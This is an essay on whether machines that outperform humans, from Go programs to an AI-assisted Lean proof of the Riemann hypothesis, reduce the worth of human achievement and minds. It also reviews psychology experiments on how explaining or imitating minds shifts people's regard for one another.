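In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls hearing Hofstadter tell a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified" of EMI, a program that composed music in the style of Chopin and others. He was afraid that creativity and emotion would turn out to be a "bag of tricks". He told her that if a small chip could trivialise a mind like Chopin's, it would "destroy my sense of what humanity is about".

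In public he sounded calmer for some years. The headline of *Q&A*, Quartz's interview with him at 72, describes AI as "far from intelligent". But in a podcast interview in June 2023 he said that language models made him "feel diminished", and that humans were perhaps about to be eclipsed "and rightly so". That summer he complained in *The Atlantic* about an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought it sounded nothing like him, and he told the real story of the book.

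### Simpler, better and faster

One of the reasons Hofstadter gave for his distress in 2023 was that the mind seemed simpler than he had thought. He was astonished that a language model could appear to think deeply when signals pass through its network in only one direction. That description is a little misleading, because each word the model produces becomes part of its input for the next, so the whole process contains a loop. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers is also not much like a small chip.

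EMI is even weaker evidence about Chopin's mind, because the program had Chopin's mazurkas to imitate, whereas Chopin had to write them. Hofstadter could have responded to EMI as he did to Deep Blue, by saying that imitating Chopin is more mechanical than anyone had realised. He might answer that he had always taken the music as a sign of its composer's depth, and that the sign is less reliable if a shallow process can produce it. That is true of an unfamiliar mazurka by an unknown composer, but we know from other evidence that Chopin had an inner life. Even if his brain turned out to work by simple means, showing that his mind was worth less would require a further argument that a mind's worth depends on its complexity.

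Hofstadter also feels inferior because the machines know much more than he does and work much faster. This is a comparison, so it affects people's significance but not their intrinsic value. It also doesn't support "rightly so", since a person who forgets names doesn't deserve to make way for a machine with a better memory.

His remaining reason is speed. He said that it might be acceptable for machines to overtake humanity over hundreds of years, but that it is happening in a few years. This is a good reason to be frightened, because people need time to change their laws, careers and expectations. But it doesn't show that people are worth less, because if being surpassed made human life worthless, it would do so at any speed.

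So none of his reasons shows that people have lost worth, but they might show that human accomplishments have lost some. That depends on where the worth of an accomplishment comes from.

### Difficulty and competence

In her 2015 book *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford says that an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult, which for Bradford means it takes a lot of effort. The person must also bring about the product competently, understanding well enough how her actions lead to it. Tying a shoelace is usually too easy to be an achievement. A man who struggles all day to fix a jammed printer, and clears the jam only by accidentally knocking the printer off the desk, has made an effort but hasn't been competent.

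Bradford thinks achievements are valuable partly because they exercise the will and the ability to reason. They can therefore be valuable even if what they produce isn't worth much. A climber who reaches a summit has achieved something that tourists who took the cable car haven't, even though her climb only gets her to the same place and the same view.

Suppose a woman spends four years proving a theorem, and a machine then proves it in an afternoon. The machine's proof doesn't change how much effort hers took or how well she understood it, so on Bradford's account her achievement is the same. It would be the same even if the machine had finished a day before she did, without her knowing. The machine's proof might not be an achievement at all, since using a lot of electricity is not the same as making an effort.

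This account can seem to put too much value on difficulty. A man who does his tax return in Roman numerals makes it much harder, but few people would admire him for it. Bradford's defenders can reply that the man's perseverance has some value, though he could have used it on something better. They also have to explain artists who work with ease. If Chopin wrote a mazurka in an hour, they can point to his years of practice. But if the practice was easy for him too, the mazurka would be less of an achievement and just as good a piece of music. The value of achievement therefore can't be the only value that accomplishments have.

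### What machines do take away

A patient who needs a medicine doesn't care how hard it was to discover. Suppose the woman's theorem makes possible a treatment that saves a thousand lives a year. Her work saves ten thousand lives if nobody else would have proved the theorem for ten years, but only about three if a machine would have proved it the next day. She has achieved just as much in Bradford's sense in the second case, but she has made far less difference to other people. Many people work hard mainly to make that kind of difference, so this is a real loss for them.

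Others want to be first. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes Jacob Tsimerman, who this year won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He has often found beauty in mathematics, but he most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does, which he can't do if a machine solves them first.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) measures a mathematician's contribution by the product. Guo would give no credit for anything in a research paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The mathematician would get credit only for what was indispensable, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the result.

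This seems a sensible rule for a journal, which has little reason to publish what anyone could get from a program in an afternoon. But it is a strange measure of what a person has accomplished. Suppose a paper contains a new idea, a long calculation and a survey of earlier work. Once tools can do the calculation and the survey, only the idea counts under the rule. If next year's tools can also come up with the idea, the paper loses most of its remaining merit, though its author has done nothing differently. Guo's rule measures what the world still needs from mathematicians rather than what they did, which is the subject of Bradford's account.

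### Go after AlphaGo

Board games are a good test of Bradford's account, because a winning position is useless outside the game. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy the game.

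Most professional Go players kept playing, and they got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the chance was 49 per cent after the player's move and 52 per cent after the program's, the player had given up three percentage points.

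Go players' decisions became significantly better after machines surpassed them. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these new moves were more often good than before. For example, most experts before AlphaGo thought that invading a corner very early in the game was a mistake. Programs did it often, and professionals soon took it up.

Copying the machines seems to explain only part of the Go players' improvement. Copying would raise the score automatically, since a program was doing the marking. According to a 2023 essay by the writer Henrik Karlsson, Shin and colleagues attributed about 40 per cent of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from a program. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice. This suggests players had learned something general, and they had to work out much of it for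 themselves, because a Go program gives moves and probabilities but no reasons.

The public didn't lose interest in chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022, and far more people watch human champions than watch programs play each other, although the programs play better.

Bradford's account fits most of this. Playing well is as hard for a human as it ever was, so there is as much to admire. But the account doesn't cover everything players care about. Lee had wanted to be the best at Go, and being the best human player was no longer enough for that.

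### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians could also carry on as Go players have, even if machines do better. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, accept that a game of Go can be "an achievement in defeat", but they call taking the same view of mathematics an unnecessary retreat, because mathematics isn't a game. People also want to know whether its theorems are true, and why.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for estimating that count gives 38,263 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a trillion is at most about 1.1 million, and the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

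On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

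- The statement was the right one. The library already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had approved, so, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
- The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same file.
- The code proved that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
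- Every step followed. Several separate programs checked the logic, and two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The result is beyond reasonable doubt, but Cornelißen wrote on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the proof. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) puts the AI's explanation at more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to other mathematicians helping to explain the new ideas in the proof.

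### Was proof only a proxy?

Mathematicians had begun arguing about this before the Riemann proof. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

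The medallists argue that when a person solved a famous problem, she almost always had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors gave students problems mainly to develop the students' skills. A machine can now produce a solution without any of this happening, much as a pupil who finds the answer sheet can get full marks without learning anything. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could do more harm than good.

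Mathematicians said that proofs were only a proxy for understanding long before machines became good at them. Collas (2026) quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding". A sceptic may still find the timing suspicious if mathematicians stress this view now, and universities did give jobs and prizes mostly for proofs.

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could write a long, complicated proof without understanding what made the theorem true. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that an AI hasn't solved a problem if it has produced only a logical proof. That defines "solve" too narrowly, since a logical proof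 of the Riemann hypothesis would still tell people that it was true, which they wanted to know. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they say that mathematicians wanted more than this.

The mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, already took up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A whole community may have to work out what an AI's proof means, as it would with a difficult human one. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one person must be able to understand each proof in full. But some mathematician had understood each part of the classification when writing it, so a confused reader could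 look for someone to ask, while readers of Alpöge's 17 million lines have no such person for most of them.

Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that a "motivated explanation", which helps people see where an idea comes from, should earn as much academic credit as a proof used to. This would encourage the work that the Riemann proof now needs. But AI systems may soon write better explanations than people do, and anyone who bases the worth of mathematicians on products that machines can't yet make will probably have to keep choosing new ones.

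Understanding is safer, because nobody can understand something for someone else. A machine can give a student a perfect explanation of why there is no largest prime, but she still has to follow it. When she does, she has achieved something in Bradford's sense, although people have known the proof for more than two thousand years. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no sense in leaving problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. That seems right, because a person who wants to know why a theorem is true gains from a good proof whether a human or a machine found it.

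### Whose proof is it?

Mathematicians also disagree about who deserves the credit for such work. De Toffoli and Duede report that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement started a debate about how much people and machines had each contributed. The medallists complain that solutions are often announced too hastily to cite relevant earlier work, which they say raises questions of plagiarism. Guo wants authors to disclose what AI tools did for them, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof.

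Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof is hard to measure. Häggström describes it as "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. By Bradford's standard, Alpöge has a good claim to credit for whatever he steered with effort and expertise. He has a weaker claim to any steps that Claude found and he didn't follow, because the standard requires a person to understand how their work leads to the result. Those steps may not be anyone's achievement, however valuable they are.

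Part of the difficulty is that an author's name both gives credit and identifies who will answer questions and correct mistakes. A company can correct a paper without having understood it, and a model might explain a step without being answerable for anything. Earlier mathematicians also have a claim to credit, since AI systems learned from their work. Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, credits OpenAI's papers with "some tremendous ideas" but complains that they are atrociously written and break the profession's rules on attribution. Those rules matter for understanding as well as fairness, because tracing an idea to its source is one of the best ways to learn what it means.

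### A shortage of problems

*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he said it was natural to feel the proof as an end, "a loss of a principal guiding light". He also thought it might be the dawn of something far greater across science. Mathematicians would have lost that light even if one of them had found the proof without AI, since a problem can be solved only once.

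Machines differ from human rivals in how many open problems they can solve. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems. One mathematician in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) warns that unless the profession adapts, "there's just no more math in 50 years". Calegari, who is much less worried, writes that even if OpenAI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics, it would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. Chemists still had plenty to do after the table appeared in 1869, and it helped them choose what to do next. But they also had decades to learn how to use it. Hofstadter's complaint about speed is more convincing here than when applied to the worth of human minds, because a student who starts a doctorate on an open problem this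 year can't be confident that it will still be open when she finishes.

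## What happens to people's regard for one another when minds are explained or imitated?

Hofstadter said that language models made him feel diminished, and Lee Sedol gave up Go, but most professional players kept playing. A few cases like these can't show how people in general react when someone explains a mind or builds something that imitates one. Psychologists have studied both reactions in experiments, mostly short ones with volunteers recruited online.

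### Which parts of the mind seem beyond science?

In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) asked 317 people about 46 mental phenomena, including falling in love and reaching for objects. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated whether science could one day fully explain each phenomenon and whether that idea made them uncomfortable. Each person also rated the phenomena on one of six features. The table shows how strongly each feature correlated with the answers, where 0 means no correlation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

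| Feature of the phenomenon | Science could explain it | Comfortable with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person having it knows what it is like | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Unique to humans | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Important to who someone is | −0.39 | −0.53 |
| Under conscious control | −0.39 | −0.32 |
| A sign that something is wrong | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Complex | −0.06 | −0.12 |

The last row is the most surprising. These volunteers were no more likely to consider a phenomenon beyond science when it was complex, and they cared more about whether outsiders could observe it. Hofstadter, by contrast, used to take comfort in how intricate minds are.

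In a follow-up with 122 people, Gottlieb and Lombrozo distinguished abilities that only humans have from abilities that help make humans exceptional. Filling in a tax return, for example, is presumably unique to humans, but few people would say it makes humans exceptional. Whether an ability seemed beyond science was much more strongly connected with whether it helped make humans exceptional (−0.79) than with whether only humans have it (−0.54).

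These figures compare phenomena with one another, so they show which explanations disturb people most, not how disturbed people are. Overall, people weren't very disturbed. The average comfort rating was 5.80 out of 7 in a larger study of 92 phenomena, and 5.51 among 299 Berkeley students, who had taken four psychology courses on average. Students who had taken more courses were no more comfortable than the rest.

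### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

People may even like an explanation better because it mentions smaller parts. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor gave 259 online workers and students explanations of findings from six sciences, some good and some circular. Half the participants read versions with an extra detail from a more basic science that explained nothing further. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads when another male is near. The circular explanation was that the lizards are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The extra detail was that aggression goes with high testosterone.

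On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations with the extra detail scored 1.26 on average, and those without it scored 1.04. The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. The gap between good and bad explanations was more than five times as large. The extra detail had its clearest effect when neuroscience was added to psychology explanations. In social science, where the detail came from psychology, people preferred the explanations without it.

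The researchers also published the finding in *Cognition*, and Penn Almanac's *People Prefer Reductive Explanations* reported it as a general preference. The finding now looks doubtful. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the *Cognition* study, lists one failed attempt. That attempt was a weak test, because its participants didn't clearly prefer the good explanations to the bad ones either. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, also failed to find the effect in three experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

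The narrower effect of adding neuroscience to psychology has held up better. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a small but real effect, which was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they reached jury verdicts. Prestige may partly explain it, since participants in a study by Hopkins and colleagues rated neuroscience above physics on a combined measure of rigour, difficulty and prestige. But people can like an explanation of someone's behaviour without liking that person.

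### Decisions that neurons cause

In 2007 the philosophers Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran tested whether people excuse someone whose behaviour has a mechanical explanation. Participants read that scientists expect to show how earlier events completely cause every decision, in a chain going back to before the person was born. One version described the immediate causes as the person's thoughts, desires and plans, while the other described them as chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain.

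Both versions describe determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens later. Participants were considerably more willing to say that people have free will and deserve praise or blame when the causes were described as thoughts and plans. The wording should have made little difference if people thought determinism itself ruled out responsibility.

In later work with Dylan Murray, Nahmias argued that many people misread such stories to mean that neurons bypass a person's thoughts, so that she would have acted the same way whatever she had decided. This is the worry behind Kim's exclusion argument, and the replies to Kim apply to it. If Nahmias is right, many people could keep their belief in responsibility by learning that choosing still affects what a person does, even when the choice has a neural explanation.

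Other researchers have found that wanting to hold somebody responsible makes people more likely to say free will is compatible with determinism. So a description in terms of neurons probably has less influence on a juror looking at photographs of a victim than on a volunteer thinking about decisions in general.

### Clinicians and their patients

Strawson thought that a nurse may sometimes need to see a patient as something to manage or treat. Lebowitz and Ahn (2014), in *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy*, tested whether biological explanations make mental health professionals more likely to see patients this way. Their participants were practising American clinicians, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers.

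Each clinician read about four imaginary patients. Two of the descriptions attributed the patient's symptoms to genes and brain chemistry, and the other two to events in the patient's life. Lebowitz and Ahn varied which patients got which explanation from clinician to clinician, so that a more likeable patient would not favour either explanation. The clinicians then rated how well words such as "warm", "compassionate" and "sympathetic" described their feelings towards each patient.

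Clinicians felt less empathy when the explanation was biological. The effect sizes below, calculated from the published test statistics, are the average difference between each clinician's two sets of ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Disorders | Clinicians | Explanations compared | Drop in empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and social phobia | 132 | Biology or life history | about 0.5 |
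| Depression and obsessive–compulsive disorder | 105 | Biology or life history | about 0.4 |
| Social phobia and depression | 106 | Mostly biology or mostly life history | about 0.3 |

These effects are moderate. The one in the last row is the most relevant to real clinics, where clinicians usually hear about both biology and life history. In the first two studies, the drop appeared in both psychiatrists and clinicians without medical training. Clinicians also expected psychotherapy to help less when the explanation was biological.

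Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that biological explanations may make patients look like systems of interacting parts, or like a different kind of person. But their results have another possible explanation. A clinician who learns that a man's depression began after his daughter died knows something sad about him that a paragraph on brain chemistry would not have told her. Perhaps his story raises her empathy, and the chemistry does not lower it. Lebowitz and Ahn acknowledge that they can't tell which happened, because they gave clinicians an explanation for every patient.

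Lebowitz and Ahn also considered whether biological explanations might instead increase empathy by reducing blame. They mention an experiment in which judges gave a convict a shorter sentence after reading a biological explanation of his psychopathy. *Q: Is Addiction a Brain Disease or a Moral Failing?* describes a meta-analysis by Kvaale and colleagues in which biological explanations did reduce blame, but *Languaging psychopathology* cites more recent evidence that they may not. Both reviews report that biological explanations make people more pessimistic about recovery and more likely to think patients dangerous, so a person can blame a patient less and still not want to live near him.

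None of these studies of explanation gave people a good functional explanation of an ability. The clinicians read about the causes of disorders, Nahmias's participants read a bare statement that neurons cause decisions, and Hopkins and colleagues deliberately added details that explained nothing. So the studies don't test Dawkins's claim that people marvel more at something once they understand how it works. They also don't show that explained minds lose their appeal the way Turing and Weizenbaum noticed that explained programs do.

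### A robot that dances

Research on imitation has to deal with two opposite tendencies in comparison. Someone who has just thought about a politician caught in a scandal tends to trust politicians in general less. Psychologists call this assimilation, because the judgement of the group moves towards the example. But someone who has just thought about Michael Jordan tends to rate her own athletic ability lower. This is called contrast, and it happens because Jordan is so exceptional that she uses him as a standard instead of as a typical case.

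Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, predicted that machines with apparent emotions would produce assimilation, meaning that people would see humans and machines as more alike. People rate such machines as more humanlike than other machines, but still well below humans, so assimilation should lower their opinion of humans.

In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Half saw it dance and half saw it do parkour, running and jumping over obstacles. Everyone then read about companies that wanted to replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house workers in tiny capsules or track their every movement with wristbands. Those who had seen the dancing supported these plans more, by 3.04 to 2.64 on a seven-point scale. The difference is 0.38 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the dancing group would be more supportive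 than a random person from the parkour group about 61 per cent of the time.

Two later experiments involved real money. In one, 280 people read about AI that was either good or bad at understanding emotions. They then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to have a chance of winning an Amazon or a Costco gift card. In the other, 331 people read about a virtual customer-service assistant and could give a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of human customer-service staff.

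| | Emotionally skilled AI | Less emotional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Amazon card | 65% | 52% |
| Humanness of an average person (0 to 100) | 78 | 83 |
| Humanness of AI in the same study | 41 | 27 |
| Gave the bonus to the fund | 37% | 50% |
| Humanness of a human operator | 84 | 88 |
| Humanness of the virtual assistant | 39 | 28 |

Both differences in behaviour are 13 percentage points, but the samples were too small to measure them precisely. If the groups were about equal in size, the true differences could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points.

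The gift-card study also lacked a neutral article. People in the comparison group read that AI "can't really 'feel' emotions like people do" and that it lacks human empathy. That might have reminded them how much human feelings matter and made them less willing to choose Amazon. If so, part of the difference between the groups came from the comparison group thinking better of people, not from the other group thinking worse of them.

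In a study of 651 people, some read about a fairly neutral program that summarised survey answers. They scored 2.86 on a seven-point measure of dehumanisation, which asks, for example, whether people in general are cold and mechanical like robots. Those who read about an AI that diagnosed illnesses scored 2.92, practically the same, and those who read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions scored 3.12. Reading about an AI with emotional skill therefore slightly lowered people's opinion of humans, but reading about one skilled at reasoning did not.

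### A robot with X-ray vision

Kim and McGill then managed to reverse the effect. They showed 451 people the same videos of Atlas, but told half of them that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. On the same measure of dehumanisation, the averages were:

| | Robot danced | Robot did parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| X-ray and other unhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

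Watching an ordinary robot dance lowered people's opinion of humans, but watching a robot with X-ray vision dance raised it. This counts against explaining the drop simply as hurt pride. If people thought less of humans because machines were better, the robot with superior eyesight should have lowered their opinion even more.

### Moving the definition of a human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, found what looks like the opposite of assimilation. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they became interested when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players and they noticed that people kept bringing up what AI still couldn't do.

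Researchers listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. About 800 people then read an article, either about the AI revolution or about the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings. The effect appeared repeatedly across the project's five studies, which included 5,111 people, and even a brief mention of advances in AI could produce it.

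Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits they share with machines, but they reported for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that this didn't happen. People who read about AI thought logic was as essential to being human as people who hadn't read about it did. These readers seem to have defended human distinctiveness by giving some traits more weight while still valuing the others.

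Love, morality and spirituality are on the list of distinctive attributes, and Gottlieb and Lombrozo's participants were reluctant to accept scientific explanations of similar phenomena. This suggests that people may be protecting much the same part of human life from both explanation and imitation.

### The same picture with a different label

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) examined art, where people's claim to be unique has recently been challenged. In four experiments with 1,708 people, participants liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when its label said that AI had made it. The difference was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

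Millet and colleagues interpret this as a defence of a threatened view of the world, but it could also be a reasonable inference. Someone who believes that creativity requires a human mind will see less creativity in a picture after learning that no human painted it. She may be wrong about creativity, but she needn't feel threatened to draw that conclusion. On Bradford's account, an achievement includes the effort behind it, so a label can change what there is to admire even though the picture stays the same. These experiments show that people care how an artwork was made, but they don't show whether people are wrong to care.

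### Does similarity explain the results?

Experiments seem to show that machines make people think both worse and better of humans, partly because the experiments asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked which traits are essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how fully people in general have such traits. Someone could think warmth is the most important part of being human and also that most strangers have little of it.

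Similarity might explain the rest. If a machine seems enough like us, it affects our idea of what people are like, and if it seems very different, we define ourselves against it. We can express assimilation as a weighted average:

judgement of people = (1 − *w*) × usual judgement + *w* × judgement of the machine

Here *w* is the weight given to the rating of the machine when judging people. In the gift-card study, suppose the group that read about unemotional AI rated people as it usually would, at 83.4. The other group rated AI at 40.9 and people at 77.8, so *w* is about 0.13. In the customer-service study, *w* is about 0.09. A contrast effect would make *w* negative.

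According to the formula, assimilation lowers people's opinion of humans only because they rate machines lower than humans, as they usually do at present. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people held even the highest-rated AI in its survey, a self-driving Tesla, only about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. If people came to think of machines as kinder and more sensitive than humans, assimilation should raise their opinion of humans. Nobody has tested that prediction in these experiments, and doing so would be a good way to check the theory.

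Some evidence already supports the similarity explanation. It predicts that an emotional machine will have more influence than one that only reasons, provided that people consider feelings more central to being human. It also predicts the reversal with the X-ray robot. But Kim and McGill only inferred that this robot seemed less like a human. They measured how much mind it seemed to have, and its unusual vision made no difference to that. Their inference is plausible, but measuring similarity directly would be better.

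Similarity explains the other results less well. Millet and colleagues' participants saw identical pictures, so their opinions changed because of what they believed about the maker. Santoro and Monin's readers might also have responded to the contrast with AI by downgrading logic and memory, but they didn't. With the clinicians, it is unclear which similarity matters. A biological explanation might make a patient seem more like a machine, or just less like the clinician, and either could reduce empathy. So similarity probably explains much of what happened with the robots, but a single scale from "like us" to "unlike us" can't explain all these results.

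### What happens after months of use?

Nearly all these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes of watching a video or reading a few paragraphs. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might react more strongly, or stop noticing. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they have asked whether people who routinely use such systems still feel threatened.

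The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a project that should provide better evidence. It runs from January to December 2026 and includes a randomised trial that follows people over several months of using language models. The researchers want to know whether prolonged use changes what people expect of one another and how willing they are to help or harm others. They suggest that a chatbot's knowledge, speed and constant agreeableness could make other people seem disappointing by comparison. This contrast would harm people's regard for one another, whereas contrast with the X-ray robot improved it. The effect may depend on whether someone is thinking about what machines lack or what they do better.

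### Felt loss and actual loss

In the customer-service study, people who had read a paragraph about the emotionally skilled computer assistant rated a human operator about 4.6 points lower on humanness. The paragraph changed only their impression of the operators, who felt as much as before and whose mental health mattered just as much.

Experiments of this kind measure how much worth people see in one another and how they act on it. They can't show that anyone has gained or lost worth, just as a survey of people's fear of flying can't show that aeroplanes have become more dangerous. The value of love, for example, didn't rise because some volunteers read about AI instead of trees.

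Most people think that a society that despises its slaves is making a terrible mistake, even if everyone in it shares the contempt. The society couldn't be mistaken if its opinions created people's basic worth. This is a reason to reject the possible objection that worth is simply a matter of being valued by others, though that is roughly true of prestige and of the price of a translator's work.

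People can be harmed when others feel less regard for them, even if nobody's worth is in doubt. The fund for customer-service staff got fewer donations from one group than from the other, and a depressed patient may recover more slowly with a therapist who feels less for him. Companies therefore have reason to be careful about how they present machines, and doctors about how they explain illness.

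The experiments do give us a reason to distrust some of our reactions. A factory worker needs a proper meal just as much whether a robot on a screen is dancing or jumping over boxes. If watching the robot dance makes us care less about his lunch, our concern has changed without our learning anything about him.
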